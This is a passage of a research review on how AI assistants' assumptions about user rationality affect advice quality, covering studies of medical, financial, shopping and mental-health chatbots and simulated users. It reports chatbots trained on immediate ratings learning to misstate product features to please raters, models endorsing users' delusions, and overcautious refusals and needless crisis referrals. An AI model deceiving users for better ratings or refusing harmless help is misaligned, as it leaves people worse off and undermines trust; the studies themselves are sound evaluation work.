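The researchers needed a simulated builder to train it, so they compared eight. Two sought reward as efficiently as they could, one of them with some randomness, which approximates noisy rationality. Three imitated recordings of five people, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both reward-seekers and the best builder from each of the other two groups. Prediction error is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually did.

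| Simulated builder | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, with randomness | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-seekers predicted people's actions poorly and built far too fast. The imitator predicted each action best, but its small errors accumulated until it had built much less than a person would. Adding planning to the imitator corrected most of this shortfall with little loss of accuracy, and assistants trained with builders that combined imitation and planning generally worked best across all the simulated builders.

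Laidlaw and colleagues then had real people build the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with one that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. People needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

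The study shows that an assistant with a realistic human model can help people, but not how much the realism contributed, because it did not pair real people with an assistant trained with a reward-seeking builder.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with a language model playing the user. If the simulated user were too rational, the chatbot would learn to help somebody who reads everything and answers every question correctly. (How closely simulated users resemble real ones is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

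### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, found that people assessing medical scenarios with a chatbot's help did much worse than the chatbots did alone. They gave 1,298 people written scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, any source the participant liked.

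| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Users left out symptoms that the model needed, and when a model did mention a relevant condition, users often did not include it in their answer. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict where real people would fail.

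The 94.9% is a generous comparison, because models working alone received the whole scenario, while models working with participants received only what the participants typed. The models alone also often chose the wrong level of care, so even perfect users would have received a good deal of bad advice.

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 600 people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked whether the symptoms called for an ambulance, a doctor or self-care. Participants then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so ChatGPT received the full description.

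Ada raised people's accuracy from 53.2% unaided to 64.5%, while accuracy with ChatGPT went from 54.8% to 54.2%. The largest difference was in cases where self-care was enough. Ada raised accuracy in these cases from 13.1% to 36.9%, and ChatGPT lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%. Of the people who changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 less urgent care.

These results fit two explanations. ChatGPT may have given overcautious advice that people followed, or reasonable advice that alarmed them. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the tools, and some described experiences that fit the second explanation. One had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first. Others could not reconcile several possible diagnoses and decided to see a doctor quickly. A careful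 reader might have noticed that the frightening diagnoses were unlikely, but participants complained that ChatGPT, unlike Ada, gave no numbers showing this.

The room for improvement may also be small. Across 19 studies, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, found that language models alone chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%. Newer products still make serious mistakes that no improvement in the user's behavior would correct. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies.

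Users with relevant knowledge can gain a great deal from AI assistance. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students knew which details of a case mattered and could judge whether a suggestion fit. Lay people often can't do this, so an assistant that worked well for these students could easily fail patients who used it themselves.

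### Financial, legal and personal advice

Financial experiments can define a best choice more clearly than medical ones. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people decided how much to invest per period and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. The first fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the second charged 6 units and 3%. Before any growth, an investor who puts in 45 units per period keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 of each contribution with the first fund and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with the second. The first fund is therefore better for this investor however the index moves.

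Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot built on GPT-5 mini raised this to 87% when instructed to promote the better fund and lowered it to 34% when instructed to promote the worse one. Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference. When asked neutrally, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time. Many investors missed an error that two multiplications would have exposed, so relying on users to check an assistant's advice is very risky. However, the researchers caused this error deliberately, and it did not result from the model's assumptions about investors.

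*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing misreading. Participants played investors whose preferences they learned from a short story. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed them, wrote a profile and then discussed four stocks with them. The researchers scored how closely each participant's final ranking of the stocks matched an expert's ranking for the same investor, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (perfect agreement).

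| Adviser | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|
| No profile | 0.11 |
| Profile, more than half of the preferences correct | 0.48 |
| Profile, half or fewer correct | −0.23 |

People whose adviser had misread them ranked the stocks worse than people whose adviser knew nothing about them. They also could not tell that the advice was worse, as they rated advisers with and without a profile nearly the same, apart from a higher score for providing information. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one, although people who used the extroverted one ranked the stocks worse.

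The misreadings may not have caused the bad choices, because Takayanagi and colleagues did not decide at random whom the model would misread. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, which could have spoiled both the interview and their ranking. The model also failed most often with one of the three investors, a risk-taker, whose stocks may have been harder to rank. Only 29 people provided usable data in this part of the study. It is also unclear whether the misreadings came from an assumption of rationality. Some came from the model inventing preferences, although taking a confused answer at face value is the kind of mistake that such an assumption would produce.

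Some evaluations assume that people will do exactly what the assistant says. MIT Sloan describes a 2026 study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for financial advice and researchers simulated the results of following the models' answers for life. According to Stanford GSB, most of the simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, while around 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000. The models also raised considerations that users had left out, such as keeping some money easily accessible, which 83% of answers mentioned but only 6% of users had raised. But the simulation measures the quality of the advice, not whether people would follow it, and an actual saver may give up after a month.

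People often report following AI advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised this share from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even for the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Yet the people who discussed these personal topics ended up with no better well-being than those who had chatted about hobbies. The results are self-reported, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so some of the advice was probably very easy to follow.

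In other experiments, people rely too little on AI advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports that 89 people who worked with seven artificial advisers used the advice less than they could have. A designer therefore can't assume that people will follow advice too readily or that they will resist it.

The evidence on legal help is much weaker. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) collected accounts by Reddit users who had taken legal advice from AI. Among posts that described a definite result, favorable accounts outnumbered unfavorable ones by roughly 20 to 1. People who win may be more likely to post, and nobody verified the results they reported. Success was less common when the opponent had a lawyer (25.8%) than when neither side did (50.0%), which suggests the other side's resources matter too.

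### Testing whether the assistant's belief is the cause

These trials show that good information often fails to produce good decisions, because users omit facts, miss the important line or accept a wrong answer. None of them measured what the model expected its user to do or changed that expectation to see whether the help improved. A chatbot might write a long, confusing answer because it expects a careful reader, because raters preferred long answers during its training, or because its developer wanted every possible warning included. A model may also form an accurate expectation and not use it, as when Qiu and colleagues' models inferred a traveler's preferences and then recommended a flight that didn't fit them.

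An older experiment shows that modeling the user can improve advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to an AI's stated confidence. They then adjusted the AI's displayed confidence, and hundreds of participants made better final decisions in four kinds of task. The method worked by making the AI look more certain than it was, which many users would object to. The advice also did not come from a chatbot.

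A similar experiment could test how an assistant's belief about its user's ability affects the help it gives. Participants would choose an insurance plan for a described household, so the researchers would know which plan was best. A language model would choose between showing all ten plans, showing a shortlist and asking a question first. One group's assistant would receive an accurate report that people like this user find the best plan in a full list 40% of the time. Another group's would receive a false report of 95%. A third group's would receive no report, which would show whether the model by default behaves as if its users were highly capable. In separate prompts, the researchers would ask each version to predict the user's success, to check that the reports had changed its estimate.

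If the first group chose better plans, the reason might just be that the report of 40% led the assistant to give shorter answers, which might help everyone. The researchers could check this by repeating the experiment with trained insurance brokers who actually find the best plan 95% of the time. The assistant that received the 95% report should help these brokers more, because a shortlist would sometimes leave out the best plan.

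About 40 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the phone contract example (40% against 72%). Detecting an improvement from 55% to 60%, which seems more realistic for a capable chatbot, would take about 1,500 per group.

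## Simulating people's reactions to judge whether a response is harmless

Bleach removes mold from bathroom tiles but gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic cleaner. Suppose 100,000 people read a chatbot's answer that recommends bleach and warns against mixing it with acidic cleaners, and everyone who ignores the warning breathes some of the gas. An evaluator that assumes 99% of readers will heed the warning predicts that 1,000 people will be exposed, but if only 85% heed it, 15,000 will be.

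If one exposed person in 100 needs treatment, the evaluator predicts 10 injuries per 100,000 readers, but 150 occur. A developer that accepts at most 50 would therefore pass an answer that should fail. The evaluator overestimated the share of careful readers by only 14 percentage points, but it underestimated the harm by a factor of 15 because all the harm comes from the small group who ignore the warning. If it had expected 50% of readers to heed the warning and 36% did, it would have underestimated the harm by a factor of only 1.3.

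The developer could test the answer on simulated readers. If they were as careless as real readers, 20 would usually be enough to reveal the problem, since there is only a 4% chance that all 20 would heed the warning. If they were as careful as the evaluator expects, there is an 82% chance that all 20 would heed it, and simulating thousands more would only confirm the evaluator's mistaken estimate.

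### Where the prediction enters

A chatbot can predict the consequences of its own answer before sending it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, had a model draft an answer, list events that might follow from it, and then events that might follow from those. The model labeled each event by likelihood, timing and severity, described how the worst ones would affect groups such as small business owners, and rewrote its answer. With the open model Vicuna, the rewritten answers beat ordinary chain-of-thought answers 95% of the time on one set of safety prompts and 61% on another.

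The researchers point out that the predicting model doesn't need good values, because it only forecasts events. However, it does need to predict how people will behave. The method starts by predicting what would happen if somebody followed the advice, so it could easily miss a reader who follows only half of it, such as one who uses bleach without noticing the warning.

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, both in tests and to produce rewards in training. One such grader, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), is told to judge how much harm a response could cause "if read, believed, or acted upon by a user". Another, in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), is told to judge whether the answer "gave enough warnings". Neither is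 told to estimate how many readers would believe the response or heed the warnings, so a grader could give the bleach answer full marks for its warning whether 99% or 85% of readers heed it.

In other safety tests, a language model plays the user. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis who talked to popular characters on Character.AI. Before and after each conversation, GPT-4o filled in a psychiatric questionnaire as the patient. The scores worsened in more than 34.4% of the simulations. The test measures only these predicted reactions, so it can be no more accurate than GPT-4o's guess about how a patient would feel. If the simulated patients were unaffected by cruelty that would upset real ones, the test would rate a dangerous character as safe.

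### Why ratings given on the spot can mislead

People who rate a chatbot often have to predict consequences. A customer who has just chosen a television on a chatbot's advice doesn't yet know whether it suits her, so her rating reflects what she expects. The chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating the television's good points and leaving out the bad ones, and training on her ratings rewards it for doing so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimizes for it.

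Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. (Two of them, Ryan Liu and Thomas Griffiths, also worked on the 2024 paper about models' assumptions of rationality.) The rater gives hindsight feedback, which is a rating of the advice after its consequences are known or simulated. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to value a conversation, which in simplified form are:

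Foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from what the person believes after the conversation

Hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from what a world model predicts

Here, s is the state of the world, including the television's real features, and U is how good the result is for the person. A world model predicts what happens next, and it can do this without being given the chatbot's claims.

Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to the customer, one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely tells her that a 4K set is 8K, and she becomes 95% sure of it. The foresight value of buying the set is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If a world model assigns 95% probability to the set being 4K, the hindsight value is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. If an honest answer would have led her to buy nothing, on-the-spot ratings favor the lie and hindsight ratings favor the honest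 answer.

The method works in five steps:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or nothing.
3. The world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares the service with that of another store's chatbot and picks the better one, taking the outcomes into account.
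5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like the preferred ones.

With partial hindsight, the customer learns only some of what happened, as in real life. A customer who bought a television might find out whether it has the feature she needed, but one who didn't buy anything wouldn't find out. With oracle hindsight, the customer has all the information about the outcome.

Some consequences take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater is noisily rational and sees N steps into the future, the part she misses can change the difference between two outcomes by at most:

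γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. The proof assumes that the rater judges the outcomes she sees by their real value to her, so it doesn't cover someone who blames good advice for bad luck.

### Experiments with shopping chatbots

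Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each. The larger Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customer and the rater and served as the world model, so no people took part in the training.

The score for true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if she bought something that lacked the required feature. If she bought something suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. In one example, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

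The table shows the shopping results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO and PPO are two common training methods. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, while PPO first uses them to build a reward model.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
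| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings produced chatbots that customers rated highly but that left them worse off than buying nothing, which scores 0. It also raised satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurants and courses. The effect extended to tests of whether a model makes things up, where Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after shopping training with immediate ratings, and 0.50 after shopping training with hindsight.

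Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided what to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
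|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is good evidence that hindsight can correct a misleading rating. It is weaker evidence about physical or psychological harm, because the worst outcome was an unsuitable purchase that the participants hadn't paid for.

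### If the simulated customer is too careful

Liang and colleagues argue that their method can tolerate errors in the world model because the chatbot's answer doesn't influence those errors. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that a television has 8K resolution, the chatbot gains nothing by lying about it. Their results support this. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes in PPO training, true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

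This argument applies to how televisions turn out, but not to how customers decide. A customer's decision depends on what the chatbot tells her, so if simulated customers read more carefully than real ones, training can favor answers that work only for careful readers.

For example, suppose the chatbot can give a long answer that mentions a television's missing feature in the last line. The answer scores 1 if the customer notices this and buys the right product, and −1 if the customer misses it and buys the wrong one. A simulated customer notices it 99% of the time, so the average score is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A real customer notices it 60% of the time, so the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A short answer that recommends one slightly expensive but suitable product scores 0.9 with both. Training on the simulated customer would therefore favor the long answer, although the short one is much better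 for real customers. Hindsight feedback from real customers would reveal the problem, because many of them would end up with the wrong television.

Liang and colleagues did not test what happens when the simulated customer is more rational than real ones. Their closest test used a weaker world model, but its error was that it simulated outcomes less accurately. They also compared the simulated customer with people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 26%. Comparing the model with the majority can also miss the people most at risk. If 18 out of 30 people notice a missing feature, a simulated customer who notices it agrees with the majority, even though the other 12 buy the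 wrong product.

This simulated customer may have been too rational, because it reasoned in writing before each purchase. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, that step made models expect people to choose far more rationally than they do. But each customer had one clear requirement, which left little room for error, and the trained chatbot did help the 200 real participants. Any mismatch was therefore too small to cancel the benefit in this simple store. It could be larger for medical answers like the earlier one about painkillers.

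### Simulated teenagers and people with delusions

Researchers have good reason to simulate vulnerable people, since it would be wrong to expose a suicidal teenager to a chatbot just to test it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to play teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios on topics such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. Another language model graded the chatbots' replies on up to 22 safety criteria.

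When a chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the teenager. In one copy, the teenager might accept the suggestion to talk to a parent, while in another they might turn it down. The copies were identical up to that point, so comparing them shows how much the verdict depends on the simulated teenager's reaction.

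The difference was large on some criteria. When teenagers pushed back against a refusal, the chatbots' failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points on diagnosing mental illness. When they declined outside help, the rate of failing to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot rose by 17.6 points. Across all criteria, declining help raised the failure rate only from 19.9% to 23.7%. If every teenager had sensibly accepted help, the test would have missed some serious failures, but the overall score would not have changed much.

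Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructing them on how to respond also helped. The share of criteria that a chatbot failed with at least one version of the teenager fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The written reasoning of nine chatbots suggests that incomplete planning was one cause. When a chatbot recognized a risk but did not plan every step the criterion required, 58% of the replies failed, compared with 14% when it planned them all. Chatbots sometimes skipped a step deliberately, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

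In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether six chatbots overlook distress when a delusion accompanies it. They used 40 real case reports to create 30 fictional people, played by the model Qwen3.6-27B. Each person became increasingly distressed in two versions of a conversation, but held a delusional belief in only one, such as that self-harm served a spiritual purpose.

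All six chatbots recognized distress about equally well with or without a delusion, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the person to help when there was one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. Asking the chatbots to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem. They endorsed delusions less often when asked to assess whether the user was delusional and then write themselves advice on how to respond. This suggests that understanding the user more accurately can make a response safer, although the advice may account for part of the improvement.

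Neither study checked its simulated users against real conversations. Four clinicians compared candidate models for *SAFE-Teen* and rated Terra's teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but no teenagers reviewed the messages. For *Lost in Delusion*, two raters with clinical training checked that the messages expressed the intended delusions and level of distress. A message can pass both kinds of check even if real people would seldom write it. *SimAI* (2026), which also simulates vulnerable users, leaves it to future research to compare such findings with expert role-play and, where ethical, real interactions.

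*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated users. It took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had newer models reply to each one. Longer histories made some failures more common, an effect that simulated conversations of 16 or 20 turns are too short to show. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% when they were also given 350 earlier messages.

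The real transcripts can't show how the person would have reacted to the newer model, because each new reply was graded and then discarded, and the next test returned to the original conversation. A calmer reply might have ended the spiral, or the person might have argued until the model gave in, as some simulated teenagers did. Simulations do provide reactions to new replies, but predicting harm requires knowing how real people would react.

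### When the evaluator expects people to be too careless

Simulated users can also make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) simulated people with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The model playing the user had instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot toward a safety failure. This method is good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how often they would harm anyone, because most patients aren't trying to make a chatbot fail. Twenty-seven clinicians rated the exchanges as broadly realistic, averaging 4.15 out of 5, but they judged whether each exchange was plausible, not how common it would be.

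Rejecting a useful answer can itself cause harm. Suppose 99% of 100,000 readers would heed the bleach warning, but the evaluator predicts that only 85% would. It therefore estimates 150 injuries instead of 10, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The readers still have moldy bathrooms, so they look elsewhere, and perhaps 20% of them mix the cleaners because they never see a warning. The refusal then leads to 20,000 exposures instead of 1,000.

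Even if only 85% of readers would heed the warning, answering would lead to fewer exposures than refusing (15,000 compared with 20,000). The evaluator therefore has to predict what people will do both with and without the answer. Moving the warning to the first line might be better still. If 97% of readers then heeded it, there would be 3,000 exposures and 30 injuries, and the answer would pass.

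Safety tests can look for needless caution by including users who are not at risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated both psychologically healthy and vulnerable users, and the chatbots' behavior was less concerning with the healthy ones. But a chatbot could score low on concerning behavior and still give useless answers, for example by telling every healthy adult who has a bad week to call a crisis line. A test would also need to count unnecessary refusals and referrals as failures.

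## Comparisons of simulated users with real ones

Researchers have begun to check simulated users by giving people the same tasks or by comparing simulated messages with ones real customers sent.

### People in place of the simulator

τ-bench is a popular test of customer-service agents, chatbots that can also look up and change a company's records. In each task, a simulator normally plays a customer with written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

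One participant and GPT-4o each played the owner of an air purifier in a conversation with an agent. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed only those. GPT-4o gave them in full sentences and added, without waiting for another question, that it didn't remember the order number. The participant took eight messages to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three.

To summarize such differences, Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100:

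- communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages
- information pattern, such as how much the customer reveals at the start
- clarification, such as how often the customer asks questions or sounds unsure
- reaction to errors, such as frustration, blame and changes of plan
- outcomes, or how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people
- ratings, or how closely the simulator's opinion of the agent matches people's

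The scores for style, information, clarification and reactions come from counting words and patterns. If M is the simulator's figure on some count and H is the figure for people, then:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1 / 30 = 6.7. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so a simulator scores 67 whether it sounds unsure twice as often as people or half as often.

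The outcome score drops one point for each percentage point of difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over five difficulty levels. The table shows this difference beside the style score and the whole index. The figures for people come from comparing separate groups of participants with one another.

| Customer | Style score | Gap in the agent's success | User-Sim Index |
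|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 8.1 points | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 11.9 points | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 17.2 points | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 8.1 points | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, 16.7 points below that of people. Style accounts for 7.1 of those points, ratings for 3.9 and outcomes for 0.6. The index therefore mostly measures how users talk and what they think of the agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote very unlike a person, but the agent's success with it differed from its success with people only about as much as its success differed between two groups of people.

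Most general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's performance. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulated customers giving all the details at once and cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. A crude automatic check of the company's records determined success, and participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures.

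Asking a model to behave more like a person did not help in a small test. GPT-5-mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but they also expressed uncertainty far more often than people's did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and different speakers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail half of τ-bench, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference that large could easily reverse the ranking of two agents tested with different simulators.

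Seshadri and colleagues had run each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three at each level of success from none out of five to five out of five, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer instead. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed with GPT-4o, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded three times out of five. The researchers conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate tasks look easier.

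The finding about hard tasks may partly reflect chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about 33% of the time. The set of tasks with five failures therefore includes some on which the agent was just unlucky, and it would do better on those at the next attempt whoever played the customer. The levels do seem to have been unstable. When the researchers asked the simulator to be less polite and reran it, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, though the new wording may have caused some of these changes.

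Chance doesn't explain the results on the moderate tasks well. It should have moved the agent's success rate back toward the average for all retail tasks, about 68%, but the rate with people was well below 60%. However, each level had only three tasks, so one confusing set of instructions could have a large effect.

The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between the agent's success with simulated users and with real ones was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rates were 52.1% and 33.4% respectively, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but the two groups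 differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't isolate the effect of dialect.

Both groups were compared with the same simulated results, so the agent's lower success with speakers of African American Vernacular English directly accounts for much of the larger gap. A developer would still see only the simulated figure and overestimate how well the agent serves these customers. Describing the customer's background to the simulator does not reliably narrow the gap. Adding an Indian name and city shrank the gap with Indian participants by 7.9 points, but adding a Kenyan name and city widened the gap with Kenyans by 8.6 points.

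### Talking like people and deciding like people

Role-play can show whether a simulator talks like people, but it gives little information about whether the simulator decides like them. A participant told to return an air purifier, for example, won't decide to keep it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used records of real sales conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents looking for a spouse for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

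The comparison worked as follows:

1. Chen stopped a real conversation after about 30%, 60% or 90% of the parent's messages.
2. A simulator read the conversation so far and a profile of the parent, then wrote the parent's next message.
3. A language model placed both this message and the real one on a scale: 0 for resisting, 1 for exploring, 2 for engaging, 3 for considering and 4 for deciding to buy.
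4. Chen subtracted the real score from the simulated one, so a positive result means that the simulated parent was too keen.

One real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked about the price. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed the parent resisting, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Parents were considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

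The table shows the average scores for two versions of a simulator based on Claude. The instructed version had a prompt that allowed it to be bored, stall or change the subject.

| Simulator | Excess keenness, non-buyers | Excess keenness, buyers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| Instructed | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Chen's main measure is the difference in the last column, which should be 0 for a perfect simulator. The instructions hardly changed this difference, and Chen concludes that they moved the error from non-buyers to buyers without removing it.

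### What a perfect simulator would score

A simulator has no information about who will later buy. Suppose 1,000 parents have had identical conversations, and half of them will buy. The buyers' next messages average 2.4 on Chen's scale, and the non-buyers' average 2.0. A perfect simulator would reproduce the whole mixture, so its messages would average 2.2 whichever parent it was simulating. They would be 0.2 too keen for the non-buyers and 0.2 not keen enough for the buyers. The perfect simulator would therefore score 0.4 on Chen's measure, which is worse than the simulator in the study.

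The paper does not answer this objection. It reports that the labels did not depend on whether the labeling model was given the rest of the conversation. This rules out hindsight in the labels, but the simulator could still lack foresight. Chen also argues that the simulator is given the same conversation the parent saw and so lacks "not information but a behavioral mode". But the parent knows things that nobody typed, such as whether the daughter has just met someone.

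*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) suggests that this private information matters. Simulated participants in the study read other people's messages in a debate and revised their opinions. Their revisions differed significantly from those of matched people unless the simulated participants had started with realistic opinions.

The average over buyers and non-buyers is a fairer test, because a perfect simulator's errors would cancel out. This average was +0.24 for the ordinary simulator. But half of the conversations in Chen's sample ended in a payment, compared with 28% of all the conversations. Weighting the two groups by their real proportions gives about +0.31 for the ordinary simulator and +0.02 for the instructed one.

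The ordinary simulator therefore showed too much interest. This was slightly true even for eventual buyers, for whom a perfect simulator should appear to show too little. The instructed simulator, which Chen treats as a failure, showed about the right level of interest overall. It could still have been inaccurate, showing too much interest in some kinds of conversation and too little in others.

The same problem affects Chen's finding that the failure gets worse as a conversation goes on. The difference between non-buyers and buyers grew from 0.05 at the earliest point to 0.71 at the latest. But buyers' conversations end when they pay, so their late messages come just before payment and reveal a decision the simulator could not have foreseen. The average excess in the sample rose from about 0.22 to 0.35 and then fell to 0.14 across the three points.

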